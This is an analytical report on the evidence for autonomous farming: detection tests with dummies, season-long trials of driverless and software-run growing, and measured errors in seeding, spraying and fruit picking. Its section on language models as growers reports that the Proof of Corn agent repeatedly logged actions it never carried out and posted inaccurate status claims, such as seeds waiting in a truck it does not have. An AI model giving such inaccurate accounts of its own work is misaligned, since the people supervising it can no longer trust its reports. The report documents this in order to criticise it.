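A detector's errors on successive images of the same person are rarely independent. A child hidden by maize in the first image is probably still hidden in the tenth, and the detector misses all ten for the same reason. One detector might miss one image in 20 at random, while another always detects 19 people out of 20 but never detects the twentieth. Both miss 5% of images, but the first hardly ever misses a person altogether, while a machine using the second may drive into one person in 20. Safety depends on how often the system detects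 someone too late to stop, which a miss rate per image doesn't measure.

Measuring detection per image can also make a detector look worse than it is. In the orchards, the cameras took 7.5 images a second. A machine moving at 5 miles an hour needs 2.4 metres to stop, so as it approaches a person standing in the open from 20 metres away, the camera takes about 59 images while there is still room to stop. Missing the person in a third of them may do no harm. But if a worker steps out from between the trees 3 metres ahead, the camera takes only about two images in time.

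The size of the data set can mislead in the same way, because its 76,662 images amount to far fewer separate tests. They show eleven people in at most 455 videos, and neighbouring images are nearly identical.

### What stands in for a person

Testing whether a tractor stops for a real person would be dangerous, so testers use stand-ins. The ISO 18497 series includes a standard test obstacle meant to represent a seated person. According to *Unmanned Ground Vehicles in Agriculture* (Piovaccari, Franceschetti and colleagues, 2025), Japan's national farm research organisation, NARO, uses this obstacle to represent both people and objects. In its tractor test, NARO places obstacles in front of and behind the machine, which must give a warning and stop without touching them. The test is for tractors supervised by an operator in or near the field.

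NARO also offers an optional test to confirm that a stationary tractor will not start while someone is too close. Farmers commonly walk up to a stopped tractor to clear a blocked tool and may be standing in a blind spot when it restarts, so it is odd that the test is optional.

In France, the research institute INRAE tests the detection of objects and people separately. Its ARPA tests use the ISO obstacle for objects and a heated child dummy for people. The dummy stands, lies along the machine's path or lies across it. agrifoodTEF's *Qualification of safety systems for human detection and collision avoidance*, which describes the service for robot makers, says that a child-sized dummy is harder to detect. The machine drives in a straight line between rows of artificial plants. Another ARPA test adds fog and rain in a chamber, but uses the ISO obstacle. In the series as Piovaccari and colleagues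 describe it, no test combines fog with the child dummy lying on the ground.

*Safety* (2025), from the Agri-Robotics Regulatory Network (ARRNet) in Britain, sets a test for small and medium-sized robots. To pass, a robot must detect the obstacle in at least 95% of trials, react within 0.5 seconds of detecting it and stop at least 30 centimetres away. The test uses an upright, adult-sized dummy that either stands still or crosses the robot's path on a trolley. ARRNet's *HRI* (2025) describes an earlier stage that uses real adults in varied clothing, some of them partly hidden, but the robot may stand still throughout.

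A pass under these rules is little evidence of how a machine performs in bad conditions. The ground is firm and dry, and camera systems are tested in light between 100 and 1,000 lux. Direct sunlight can reach about 100,000 lux, so the test does not cover a low sun shining into the lens. The procedure also requires only five repeats of each trial. A robot that misses one dummy in five would still detect the dummy in all five trials about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Another procedure for farm machines, COVR's *Test Mobile Platform to Maintain a Separation Distance*, covers only people who stand still.

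### Testing sensors in real weather

Test chambers can produce fog or rain one at a time, but real weather mixes them with wind, dew, dust and changing light. Meltebrink, Komesker and colleagues (2022), in *REDA*, therefore put their test stand outdoors. Eight manufacturers supplied 15 detection systems, including lidar, radar, ultrasonic sensors and stereo cameras. Every three hours, day and night, the stand moves a child-sized dummy through the area each system is set to monitor, with extra runs when rain or fog sets in.

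Every six milliseconds, the stand records where the dummy is and whether the sensor reports a detection. A reading counts as a miss if the dummy is inside the monitored area and the sensor reports nothing, and as an unexpected detection if the sensor reports a detection while the dummy is outside. The tester can plot these readings to map where the sensor detects a person in a given kind of weather, and compare the map with the area the sensor was supposed to cover.

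Farming Portal's *How safe are autonomous agricultural machines?* reports that the stand spent almost two years in a German field and that Meltebrink began with a simple mannequin, which had human proportions but did not reflect light as skin does. A sensor can therefore pass or fail a test because of the dummy's surface, and a dummy suitable for testing a camera may not be suitable for testing a radar.

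This design is much better suited to measuring the effect of weather than a few runs on a dry afternoon. But the 2022 paper illustrates the method with a single flat-scanning lidar, so it does not rank the 15 systems. The stand moves its sensors at up to 2 m/s, which suits the automatic feed mixer the team first developed it for but is only about a third of the speed of a tractor at 20 km/h.

### Fewer misses or fewer false stops

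A detector on a more cautious setting reports a person on weaker evidence, so it also mistakes more dust clouds, branches and tall weeds for people. *Validation Scores to Evaluate the Detection Capability of Sensor Systems* (2024) gives the example of a tractor that stops whenever its laser scanners detect anything in the zone around it. The tractor looks safe, but dust or plants can also stop it. The paper proposes separate scores for reliability and availability, and notes that no standard yet specifies which score a machine needs.

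A maker that combines two sensors faces the same conflict. Suppose each sensor misses 5% of people and causes one false stop an hour, and their errors are unrelated. If either sensor alone can stop the tractor, it misses only 0.25% of people but makes two false stops an hour. If both must detect something before the tractor stops, false stops nearly disappear, but misses rise to 9.75%. Dust that affects both sensors raises the 0.25% miss rate of the first design, as the earlier fault-tree example showed.

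Even at the strictest setting that Pezzementi and colleagues used in their orchard tests, their detectors would produce a false detection about every two minutes. A tractor that stopped for each one would get little work done. The software can filter them out, for example by waiting until a person appears in three images in a row. At 7.5 images a second, waiting for the two extra images takes 0.27 seconds, during which a tractor at 20 km/h travels 1.5 metres. The filter would also ignore someone who keeps disappearing behind leaves.

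False stops are especially disruptive when nobody is nearby, as during Pottinger's night planting in Kentucky. If a tractor stops for a weed at midnight and nobody answers the alert, the rest of the night's work is lost. Even if someone answers quickly, ten false stops a day at 15 minutes each would waste two and a half hours.

An owner in that position has good reason to turn the sensitivity down, because they see the benefit the same day and may not notice the extra missed detections for years. ISO requires makers to restrict adjustment beyond the limits they have set, but an owner could still choose the least sensitive setting allowed. None of these tests measured how often owners do so. Slowing down in dust or tall weeds would be safer than reducing sensitivity. At 10 km/h the tractor needs only 3.3 metres to stop, so it can get a clearer reading of an object 10 metres away before it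 has to brake.

### What staged tests cannot show

Staged tests usually involve a machine in good working order. For the French child-dummy test, the manufacturer must send a technician to configure the system and check that it works. On a farm, the sensors may be dirty or misaligned after a month of work, and the person starting the tractor may not notice. Someone would have to repeat the test with the tractor in that state to know how well it detects people then.

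The British, French and Japanese tests use dummies, boxes, trolleys and the ISO obstacle, so passing them doesn't show whether a machine can detect ditches, wires or a deer lying in the grass. ARRNet allows only one obstacle in each trial, so it doesn't test whether a robot that has detected a worker also detects a child behind him.

The seasons also restrict farm experiments, as Krause, Röttgermann and colleagues (2024) note in *Field Trials and Evaluation Methods for Sensors used in Perception Systems*, which describes a test track they developed in a field. Maize stays at a given height only briefly, so a team that misses that period may have to wait a year. Artificial plants avoid the wait, but they have to resemble the real crop to every sensor on the machine, including radar and thermal cameras.

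Even an exact miss rate isn't enough to predict the number of accidents, because that also depends on how often people are in the machine's path and how they react. A staged test with a dummy measures neither. If a system misses 5% of the people in its path, a farm with one such encounter a year can expect a miss about every 20 years, while a harvest crew with one a day can expect a miss about every 20 days. Some of those people will step aside in time, but others will be asleep in the grass or wearing ear protection and may not notice the machine.

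## Trials in which machines grew a whole crop

A staged detection test lasts minutes, but a small error at sowing can lower the yield at harvest months later. A few teams have therefore handed machines or software a whole season and measured the results at the end. Pottinger's driverless planting in Kentucky, which Morgan reports he adopted to cut costs because of drought, covered only one stage of the season.

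Most of these trials fell short of full delegation, because they handed over only the work or only the decisions.

| Trial | Who decided | Who did the physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Hands Free Hectare, barley and wheat, England | A human agronomist, at least in the first year | Driverless tractor and combine |
| Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge, Netherlands | Algorithms, with full autonomy required from the third edition | Heating, vents and valves, while people handled the plants |
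| Unmanned rice farms, China | Software, according to the builders | Driverless machines, according to the builders |
| Proof of Corn, Iowa | A language model, in principle | A farmer |
| One tomato plant in a tent | A language model | Lamp, fan, heat mat and pump, after a person planted the seedling |

### A hectare of barley in England

In 2016 Harper Adams, an agricultural university in England, and the farm-technology company Precision Decisions set out to grow one hectare of spring barley. They aimed to sow, tend and harvest the crop with no operators on the machines and no agronomists in the field, according to *Hands Free Hectare 2*, a project page from AHDB, which paid for the second year.

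The team bought a small Iseki tractor and a Sampo combine, both common models, and steered them with an open-source drone navigation system. According to UKRI's *‘Hands-free’ crop harvested by robots in world-first trial*, the project cost less than £200,000, and the team chose small machines to spare the soil and work more precisely. According to the Wikipedia entry *Hands Free Hectare*, the machines carried out ten autonomous field operations in the first year. Kieran Walsh, the agronomist, still made the agronomic decisions, working remotely from information that drones and ground vehicles collected.

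The hectare yielded 4.5 tonnes. Throughout the year, the team had predicted 5 tonnes, while its agronomist had predicted 4.5, according to Harper Adams University's *Harvest completed at world-first project to farm a crop exclusively with robots*. Forecasts can't show how much of the shortfall came from the automation. A neighbouring hectare with the same seed and weather, farmed with a driver in the cab, would have been a much better comparison.

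Gaps in the drilling may explain part of the missing half tonne of barley. Kit Franklin, who led the project, told Swire (2017), in *Hands free Hectare nears harvest*, that the crop had gaps where the tractor had not driven quite straight. Harper Adams University's *The Hands Free Hectare project completes second harvest* (2018) puts these misses at 2.82% in the barley and 0.35% in the winter wheat that followed. If those are shares of the area, the unsown ground shrank from 282 square metres to 35. At the predicted yield, 282 square metres would have grown only 0.14 tonnes of barley, so most of the shortfall must have another cause, such as the soil, the weather or a forecast that was too high.

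A combine also has to empty its grain tank. The team had practised doing this on the move, with the tractor driving alongside, but had not had time to adapt the tractor as it had adapted the combine. During the 2017 harvest it sensibly kept the two machines well apart to avoid a collision, so the harvest that made the news left out one of the riskiest manoeuvres. The machines first unloaded on the move in 2018, which the team called its key achievement of the year.

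The successor project, Hands Free Farm, added the company Farmscan Ag as a partner. Farmers Weekly's *Hands-Free Farm turns to drilling after good harvest* reports a wheat yield of nearly 9.3 tonnes per hectare and above-average yields in a difficult season. This is better evidence than the barley because it compares the crop with what other farms achieved, and it is fairly convincing evidence that driverless machines can grow a respectable cereal crop. A published count of how often someone had to step in is hard to find for either project, though a farmer who wants to leave the machines alone would need that number more than the yield.

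### Software in charge of a Dutch greenhouse

In the Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge, which Wageningen University & Research runs in the Netherlands, software makes the decisions and people do much of the handling, the reverse of the English arrangement.

Automatic controls already run the climate and irrigation in a modern greenhouse. The grower still chooses the temperature, the distance between plants and when to harvest, as Wageningen University & Research's *4th edition of Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge is now really underway* explains. Teams in the challenge try to take over such choices remotely. Their software reads the greenhouse sensors and sends back targets, called setpoints, such as a daytime temperature of 21°C. The existing equipment then opens vents, heats pipes or switches lamps to meet them. Greenhouses usually dissolve fertiliser in the irrigation water, so watering decisions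 also affect how much the plants are fed.

Teams in the first Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge grew cucumbers. In the second, in 2019 and 2020, five teams each had six months to grow cherry tomatoes in 96 square metres, while a group of experienced growers managed a reference crop. Wageningen University & Research's *Artificial intelligence beats grower in Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge 2019/2020* reports that all five teams beat the growers. LEDs Magazine's *Automatoes team wins Wageningen autonomous horticultural challenge* describes the growers as working "without the aid of technology", but this is probably not literally true, because the greenhouse had many automatic controls.

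Five wins out of five is weaker evidence than it seems. Every team competed against the same growers in the same season, so one bad decision by the growers would have made all five teams look good. The winning team, Automatoes, also included employees of horticultural companies and was free to intervene in what its software did. The result shows that experts with good software can outdo experienced growers, but not that the software could have done so by itself.

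People kept working inside the greenhouse. In *Team AuTomatoes wins Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge*, the project leader, Silke Hemming, says that all the decisions can be made remotely but that people must still tend and harvest the crop and maintain the sensors.

The third edition of the Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge, in 2022, was the first to require full autonomy, according to Wageningen University & Research's *Autonomous Greenhouses 3rd edition*. The teams grew lettuce using algorithms that ran on a cloud platform. Wageningen University & Research's *Succesfull first try out with autonomous lettuce growing* reports that each team grew two crops, the first as a try-out. All the teams managed with "almost no interventions", according to LEDs Magazine's *‘Team Koala’ wins the Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge for a second time* (2022). The winning captain, Kenneth Tran, had also led the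 team that won the cucumber edition.

This is the strongest evidence in the series for fully delegating growing decisions. The task was easier because lettuce needs little care between planting and a single harvest, and because the teams could correct their algorithms after a complete rehearsal. A farmer who buys a decision system can't test it on next summer's conditions in advance. It would also help to know what the few interventions were, since one person noticing a stuck valve may have saved a crop.

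For the fourth edition, in autumn 2024, the organisers picked dwarf tomatoes, partly because the plants grow to the same height and need only one harvest, which a robot could do. Team IDEAS made the highest profit, according to Wageningen University & Research's *Winner of the 4th Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge announced* (2025). But the teams harvested a week too late on average. According to HortiDaily's *WUR announces winners of Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge*, weight is a good guide to when lettuce is ready, but a tomato plant must carry enough ripe fruit, and dense leaves hid the fruit from the cameras. Staff still repotted the plants by hand.

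Picking late set off no alarm, though a grower walking past could have checked the crop by pushing the leaves aside. The error was expensive. If a crop takes 12 weeks, a greenhouse can grow about 4.3 crops a year. At 13 weeks it can grow 4, a loss of 8%, and each crop needs an extra week of heating and lighting.

Wageningen has published the data from the first three editions, and other researchers have used them to develop greenhouse models and control algorithms.

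### China's unmanned rice farms

The boldest claims come from China, where Luo Xiwen of South China Agricultural University and his team have built what they call unmanned farms. *Research progress of intelligent agricultural machinery and practice of unmanned farm* (Luo, Liao and colleagues, 2021) describes farms where machines cover every stage from tillage to harvest, drive themselves between the shed and the field, and avoid obstacles or stop when something goes wrong. According to this journal article, the farm also monitors the whole process in real time, and software makes the decisions without people. *Key technologies and practice of unmanned farm in China* (Luo, Hu and He, 2024) presents such farms as an answer to the question of who will farm in future.

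As described, this is full delegation, except that the monitoring may involve a person at a screen. The evidence is mostly about yield. Luo, Liao and colleagues report that the rice farm's mid-season crop in 2020 and early-season crop in 2021 both yielded more than the local average. A conference abstract from Northwest A&F University gives the 2021 yield as 9.9 tonnes per hectare, against a regional average of 7.5 for the same variety.

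An official report on the Chinese news site 东北网 (2022) gives a yield of 662.29 kilograms per mu, 32% above the local average for the variety. A mu is a fifteenth of a hectare, so the yield was 9.9 tonnes per hectare, which is 32% more than 7.5 tonnes. The two reports almost certainly describe the same harvest and so aren't separate confirmations.

Several things besides driverless machines could have produced the 32% lead. Leading researchers managed the farm, while the local average includes ordinary farmers on ordinary land. The figure is also for one variety. If a farm grows five varieties, and luck moves each yield by about 10% (one standard deviation), the best of the five will come out about 12% above its usual level. Luck on that scale could explain part but not all of the lead. A fair test would have the same researchers farm two neighbouring fields, using human drivers in only one.

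The claims for a newer farm, in Dongyuan county in Guangdong province, are harder to interpret. In July 2025, China Daily reported that its 2024 yield was 8.8 tonnes per hectare, up 11% from 2023, and cited Luo's figure of 7.2 for the national average. But the farm also grew new high-yield varieties, planted them densely and varied the fertiliser, all of which a farmer could do using machines with drivers. Only 1 of the farm's 6.7 square kilometres is in the "unmanned core area", so if the yield is for the whole farm, 85% of the land it covers is outside that area.

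The same report says the farm cut labour costs by 30% compared with ordinary rice fields, so 70% of the usual labour bill remained. The figure doesn't show whether that money went to people who drove the machines, repaired them or watched them on screens. According to the conference abstract, there were 30 unmanned farms in 15 provinces by the end of 2022, growing wheat, corn, peanuts and rice. For most of these farms, published yields with a proper comparison are hard to find.

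### Language models as growers

Proof of Corn began in January 2026, after the investor Fred Wilson argued that AI could write code but could not affect the physical world. To prove him wrong, the entrepreneur Seth Goldstein set up Farmer Fred, a language-model agent meant to arrange for people to grow sweet corn and get it to a New York market by 2 August (Xu, *Can AI Grow Corn?*, 2026). A language-model agent is a program in which a model such as Anthropic's Claude reads messages and data, chooses the next step and uses tools such as email to carry it out.

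By spring the agent had emailed landowners, farmers and research institutes, run more than a hundred routine checks and spent $12.99 on a web address. People did the rest of the work. Goldstein spent an hour on the phone with a possible adviser who refused to take soil advice from a computer. Dan Nelson, an Iowa farmer whose uncle had joined the project, planted the corn on 22 May. The project's website described the agent as fully autonomous, but the agent wrote in an email to Xu that Goldstein and the two Nelsons held the real authority.

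The agent's public log (Farmer Fred, 2026) contains fifty entries covering 4 to 16 June. After planting, Nelson had emailed to ask about the monitoring equipment for the field. In all 41 checks it completed in this period, the agent noted his question, often as urgent or critical, and ended with "Executed: none". It marked the planned actions as needing a person's approval in six of these checks and recorded that no approval was needed in the other 35.

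The agent also lost track of the situation. On 5, 6 and 8 June, it said the delay was in its third straight day. In one entry on 13 June, it wrote that it was waiting for an answer from Nelson, although Nelson was the one waiting. Every second day, it posted to X as if planting were still ahead. On 12 June, three weeks after the corn was planted, it wrote, "Seeds are sitting in my truck, waiting," but it has no truck.

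The decisions in these entries were usually right, since a farmer who asks about equipment needs an answer, but they were not carried out. An irrigation controller could fail in the same way if the cable to a valve came loose and the controller kept logging commands to open it. Checking the software's decisions would not reveal this fault, so a supervisor also needs independent confirmation that the action took place, such as a reading from a flow meter on the pipe or a reply from the farmer.

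It is unclear whether anyone harvested or sold the corn. Even a good harvest would have proved little about the agent's ability to farm, because a person with money can use email to hire a farmer who knows how to grow corn.

A much smaller project came closer to handing a crop over to a machine. Semafor's *Claude grows tomatoes and crypto pays for it* describes how the developer Martin DeVido planted a tomato seedling in an indoor tent and let Claude decide how much to water it. Roughly every 30 minutes, the agent read the temperature, humidity, carbon dioxide and soil moisture and chose whether to run the lamp, heat mat, fan or pump, according to dri.es' *Claude is growing a tomato plant*. At that rate it would have made about 4,800 rounds of decisions in 100 days. DeVido, posting as @d33v33d0, reports in *CLAUDE + SOL* that the plant survived and fruited. An unofficial page, *100 days ·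 an AutonCorp experiment*, reports a crop of six to eight ripe tomatoes.

DeVido says the plant had "No human backup". But the programme entry for his talk, Anthropic's *Claude and Sol the trophy tomato* (2026), mentions a crash on day 30 and a background program for fail-safe recovery. Anyone could also watch the plant live online. The experiment is decent evidence that a language model can keep one potted plant alive with a few switches and a way to recover from crashes. But it had no comparison plant, and a simple timer might have done as well.

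### Breakdowns, refilling, transport and weather

The trials differ most from ordinary farming in how breakdowns get fixed. The greenhouse had staff on site to maintain sensors, and in England the engineers who had adapted the tractor also ran it. When a connector works loose, someone who built the system may find the fault in minutes, whereas a farmer may lose a day waiting for the dealer. A trial can therefore finish on time with a machine that would be too unreliable for a farm 50 miles from help.

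Trials on small plots understate the work of refilling machines. The English team aimed to keep people off its machines and out of the field, but that aim didn't cover work at the gate, such as loading seed. A hectare of barley takes roughly 200 kilograms of seed, which a person can load once. A hundred hectares take 20 tonnes, and a person or machine must keep bringing it to the drill, along with water and chemicals for the sprayer.

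Automated transport was most advanced in China, where Luo's machines drive themselves from the shed to the field. This works where one organisation controls the whole route, but a farmer with public roads between the fields does not have that control.

Weather is the hardest condition for a trial to cover, because the team can't control it. Suppose that one year in ten brings a flood, drought or storm that the software handles badly. A one-season trial has a 90% chance of missing such a year, and a three-season trial has a 73% chance (0.9³). Trials in greenhouses and tents avoid most bad weather, so their results carry over poorly to open fields. Hands Free Farm came through a difficult season, but this is useful evidence only to the extent that there is a record of whether people or software made the hard decisions, such as whether the ground was dry enough to drive on.

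### Why a good harvest is weak evidence of safety

Yields give almost no information about danger to people. If each of the ten barley operations took two hours, the first English trial involved 20 hours of driverless work, on a site where the team controlled who came near. The safety level Bell worked out for a commercial orchard robot allows fewer than one dangerous failure in ten million hours. A machine that failed dangerously thousands of times more often would still be very likely to get through 20 hours without hurting anyone.

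The teams also chose their sites and crops, including one hectare with a known boundary, a heated compartment and a tomato bred to ripen all at once. These were reasonable places to start, but each choice removed something that a commercial farm has to cope with, such as a footpath, a steep corner or a crop that needs picking every few days.

Most of these accounts come from people with a stake in the result. The university announced its own harvests, Luo's team described its own farm, and DeVido wrote his own retrospective. Their stake doesn't make the results false, but a team whose crop failed in June has little reason to publish, and a funder has little reason to ask what happened. If ten teams tried and only the three that succeeded published, readers wouldn't know about the seven failures.

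## Field measurements of seeding, spraying and harvesting errors

If a field yields 5% less than expected, the harvest total doesn't show whether the planter skipped, the sprayer missed weeds or the tractor packed down wet soil. Researchers and farm advisers learn more by measuring one operation at a time. People drove or attended the machines in most of these trials, so the results show how often the work goes wrong but provide little evidence of how long an error lasts when nobody is there.

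### One blocked row on an eight-row planter

A planter sows several rows at once, each through its own tube. If mud blocks one tube on an eight-row planter and the tractor keeps driving, 12.5% of the land goes unsown. Over 2,000 acres, the size of the job that Miller reported for Pottinger's driverless tractor in Kentucky, that would be 250 acres.

The loss depends on how soon someone notices the blockage. At 80 acres in a 20-hour day, the tractor plants 4 acres an hour. If someone finds the blockage after four hours, 2 acres have no seed. After six hours, 3 acres have none. If nobody notices until the corn comes up ten days later, the unseeded area reaches 100 acres. Pottinger needed about ten days to plant all his corn, so a fault on the first morning could have continued through nearly all of his planting before the first bare row showed.

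Plants beside the gap use some of the spare light and water, so the yield falls by less than 12.5%. The farmer can resow the row, but corn sown late usually yields less, and the tractor has to drive between growing plants.

A farmer checking the field won't see the blockage, because soil covers the seed in the good rows too. Detecting it requires a sensor in each tube that counts seeds as they fall. On air seeders, which blow seed through hoses, flow sensors detect blockages. The display described in John Deere's *SeedStar 2 RelativeFlow Blockage* flags a blocked or restricted hose, which could cut the delay in finding the problem from days to minutes.

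Some machines have too few sensors to detect every blocked row. Precision Planting, which sells monitoring equipment, quotes a Michigan farmer whose air seeder had one sensor for ten rows. He says three or four other rows could be blocked and he wouldn't know until the crop came up. Sellers choose their testimonials, but the problem he describes is plausible for any machine with nine unmonitored rows.

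An alarm can also be wrong. AgWeb's *Testing Seed Tube Sensors* explains that a row showing "failure" may have a broken sensor, and that the only way to tell is to get off the tractor and dig. If nobody is on the tractor, someone has to drive out to check or let the tractor keep planting. Deere's display lets the operator switch off sensors individually or in groups, which stops nuisance alarms but leaves those rows unmonitored.

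### Seeding faults that the sensors miss

A seed-tube sensor counts seeds before they reach the soil, so its count can be perfect even if the row never grows. UGA Extension (2021), the University of Georgia's advisory service for farmers, warns that planter faults are common and sometimes hard to notice, especially without a seed monitor. Even a monitor could miss several faults, such as seed bouncing out of the furrow, which is one of the problems UGA Extension lists. UT Crops' *Environmental and planting issues* adds that uneven depth and partly open furrows can make other problems worse and leave gaps in the row.

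Detecting these faults requires a different measurement. Precision Planting's display shows how much of the time the machine achieves the set depth, which should reveal a row unit riding too high. It would not reveal an incorrect depth setting, because the machine would still be achieving the set depth.

Intelinair's *AGMRI uncovers hidden equipment issue for Iowa grower* describes a planter fault in 2025. The force holding the planter's row units in the soil varied, and seedlings emerged unevenly. The grower, who farms about 600 acres, did not at first suspect his planter. A crop image from 10 June showed the pattern. Intelinair sells that imaging service, so the case is partly an advertisement, but it shows how a fault can go unnoticed until after planting, even when a grower believes he has dealt with the usual problems. Fixing the planter in June mainly helps the next crop.

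### Tillage and driving on wet soil

A heavy wheel on wet soil squeezes shut the pores that carry air and water to the roots. A tillage tool can also smear wet clay into a layer that is hard for roots to get through. Later cultivation loosens the topsoil, but compaction below the tool's reach can last for years. The farmer may see only a patch of poor growth the following summer and blame the weather.

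A driver can see the wheels sinking or soil sticking to the tool, and stop. A driverless tractor can use wheel slip as a partial substitute:

slip = 1 − ground speed ÷ wheel speed

Wheel slip is 20% when the wheels turn fast enough for 5 miles an hour but satellite positioning shows the tractor moving at 4. Software can stop the job when slip exceeds a set limit, but this works poorly where the surface has dried and the soil underneath is still wet. The tyres grip well, so slip stays low while the tractor's weight compacts the lower layer. A deep moisture probe would help, but it measures only one spot, and the wettest ground is often elsewhere, in a low corner.

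Night work makes this error last longer. Suppose it starts raining at 11 p.m., just after the last check, and the ground is too soft to work by midnight. A tractor that covers 4 acres an hour and keeps going until 6 a.m. will work 24 acres of soft ground.

A light tractor does less damage, which is one reason the English barley team chose small machines. But a small machine that has to run almost around the clock, like Pottinger's, can't easily wait two days for the soil to dry. Its owner therefore has a reason to set the slip limit too high.

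### Camera-guided spraying and the weeds it misses

Camera-guided sprayers have better field evidence than most autonomous farm equipment, because researchers have compared them with broadcast spraying, which treats the whole field.

Iowa State University Extension's *Precision Spraying Technology* (2024) reports that camera-guided spraying saved an average of 76% of herbicide, worth $15.70 an acre, in a demonstration on five soybean fields totalling 415 acres. The savings in individual fields were 90.6%, 87.6%, 87.2%, 71.2% and 43.9%, and depended on how many weeds each field had to begin with.

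A large herbicide saving can mean that the field had few weeds or that the sprayer missed half the weeds. The amount left in the tank is the same either way, so someone has to count the missed weeds.

*Precision agriculture research measures effectiveness of See & Spray technology* (Lovett, 2025) reports that See & Spray cut herbicide use by 43% to 59% in a three-year trial in Arkansas. Researchers treated every soybean plot with herbicide at planting, then sprayed the growing weeds in one of three ways: broadcast, with See & Spray at its most sensitive setting, or with See & Spray at its least sensitive setting. Each treatment had six plots. Blue dye in the spray let the researchers see which weeds it had missed. The main weed was Palmer amaranth, a fast-growing pigweed that has become resistant to many herbicides.

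| Result | Broadcast | Most sensitive setting | Least sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area sprayed in the first pass over growing weeds | 100% | 57.9% | 41.3% |
| Palmer amaranth surviving to harvest, per hectare | 268 | 343 | 1,380 |
| Rise in Palmer amaranth sprouting from soil samples over three years, per square metre | 783 | 1,077 | 2,246 |
| Soybean yield, kg per hectare | 4,220 | 4,350 | 4,480 |
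| Cost of spraying the growing weeds, per hectare | $227 | $141 | $119 |

At its most sensitive setting, See & Spray left only slightly more weeds than broadcast spraying and cost much less. The least sensitive setting saved another $22 a hectare but left four times as many weeds at harvest. *Precision Agriculture Research Measures Effectiveness of See & Spray Technology*, from the Arkansas Agricultural Experiment Station, quotes Norsworthy, a weed scientist on the trial, as saying that this setting sprays only larger weeds. The pigweeds that the first pass missed survived the follow-up spray and produced seed.

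Those seeds make the error grow. Weed density rose by 262% a year in plots sprayed at the least sensitive setting, enough to multiply the weeds by 13 in two years. In the other plots, it rose by 67% a year, enough to multiply them by 2.8 in two years. The low setting also increased the seed bank, the store of live weed seeds in the soil. Lovett's summary gives the increase as 280% a year, but the trial measured 198% over all three years, which is still a serious problem.

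The least sensitive setting also had the highest yield. Soybeans use energy to break down herbicide that lands on them, so the team suggests that spraying less of the crop may have helped it grow. A farmer who judged the settings by each year's yield and costs would therefore choose this one, even though it let weed seed build up in the soil, and so would software trained on the same figures.

The results come from one site, and Deere's subsidiary Blue River Technology helped fund the work. Seeds may also have spread between plots, which would have made the treatments look more alike than they were. A weaker herbicide at planting would leave more weeds for the cameras to detect, so both the savings and the number of missed weeds could differ elsewhere.

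Trials in Nebraska support the main result for sensitive settings. Leise, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested sprayers from John Deere and Greeneye Technology in corn and soybeans, and found weed control comparable to broadcast spraying. At its highest detection setting, See & Spray controlled 92% of waterhemp, another pigweed, in the soybeans, compared with 91% for broadcast spraying. Science Societies' summary of the research, *Targeted weed management with precision sprayers in corn and soybean*, advises farmers to put coverage before savings so that fewer weeds set seed.

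How much a missed weed matters depends on the species. According to the Soybean Research & Information Network's *Targeted spray technology tradeoffs and patterns*, a few escapes may be harmless if many herbicides still kill the weed, but farmers have less room for error with resistant weeds. In Arkansas, researchers have reported a Palmer amaranth population that resists seven types of herbicide used on growing weeds. Turning the sprayer's sensitivity back up doesn't make a resistant population susceptible again.

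### How wind, height and droplet size affect drift

A sprayer can also hit land it was never meant to treat. Small droplets fall slowly, and the wind carries them sideways as they fall. A rough estimate of the distance is:

drift distance = wind speed × release height ÷ falling speed

In still air, a droplet 100 micrometres across falls at about 0.27 metres a second, and one 300 micrometres across falls at about 1.2 metres a second. The table compares release from half a metre, a typical boom height for a ground sprayer, with release from 3 metres, a plausible height for a drone.

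| Droplet and release height | Wind of 3 m/s | Wind of 6 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 300 micrometres, 0.5 m | 1.3 m | 2.5 m |
| 300 micrometres, 3 m | 7.5 m | 15 m |
| 100 micrometres, 0.5 m | 5.6 m | 11 m |
| 100 micrometres, 3 m | 33 m | 67 m |

These distances are calculated, not measured in the field, and the calculation leaves out a lot. Nozzles and drone rotors push droplets downwards, which shortens the distance they drift, while evaporation shrinks them and lets them travel further. Gusts make some droplets land closer and others further away. The calculation also can't give the share of the spray that leaves the field, because every nozzle produces a mixture of droplet sizes. To measure that share, testers put a tracer dye in the tank and set out collectors at fixed distances downwind.

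Even so, the estimate shows which conditions a driverless sprayer has to monitor. If the wind speed doubles during the job, so does the estimated drift distance. A driver may notice the spray blowing towards a neighbour's garden and stop. A driverless sprayer needs a wind sensor near the nozzles and a rule that shuts them off, because that morning's forecast won't include a gust at the field edge. If herbicide reaches a neighbour's crop, the damage may take days to show, and nobody can remove the herbicide from the plants.

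Taking the driver off the sprayer spares that person hours close to the spray, but whoever mixes the chemicals, fills the tank or clears a blocked nozzle is still exposed. Drones may need filling more often because their tanks are small. A drone with a 40-litre tank must be filled 25 times to apply the same volume as one 1,000-litre tank. A fair comparison of worker exposure would therefore cover the whole job, including work at the filling station.

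### Fruit left behind, dropped or damaged

People can count some of a harvesting robot's errors the same day. In an early test, the kiwifruit robot from Bell's hazard analysis harvested 51.0% of 1,456 fruit, lost 23.4% and took 5.5 seconds per fruit. *Improvements to and large‐scale evaluation of a robotic kiwifruit harvester* (Williams, Ting and colleagues, 2019) reports a later test of the robot with new cameras and grippers on more than 12,000 fruit. It took 2.78 seconds per fruit and harvested 86.0% of the fruit it could reach, but only 55.8% of all the fruit.

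The lower percentage matters more to a grower, who has to send someone to pick the rest. In Bell's breakdown for 2018, almost certainly from the same trial, the robot picked 56%, dropped 9% and left 35% on the vines. Branches, wires or beams blocked 67% of the unpicked fruit surveyed. Another 30% looked pickable, and Bell could not explain why the robot had left it.

The robot dropped kiwifruit when its hand bumped a neighbouring fruit, failed to enclose the target or pulled hard enough to shake the vines. It also used a single set of images to pick several fruit. Kiwifruit lean on one another in clusters, so picking one could move the next from its recorded position. Taking new images before each pick would reduce this error but slow the robot down.

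Dropping fruit is much worse than leaving it, because a person can still pick what is on the vine. Ting (2018), in *Comparison between Selective and Non-selective Kiwifruit Harvesters for Economic Viability*, calculated that to break even, a robot would have to successfully pick at least 95% of the green kiwifruit it detaches, and 97% of the more valuable gold fruit. By Bell's figures, the 2018 robot successfully picked 56 of every 65 fruit it detached, or 86%.

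The requirement is so strict because the fruit is worth much more than the cost of picking it. If a kiwifruit is worth 16 times what a person charges to pick it, a grower would earn less with a robot that destroyed more than one fruit in 16 than with that person, even if the robot cost nothing to run.

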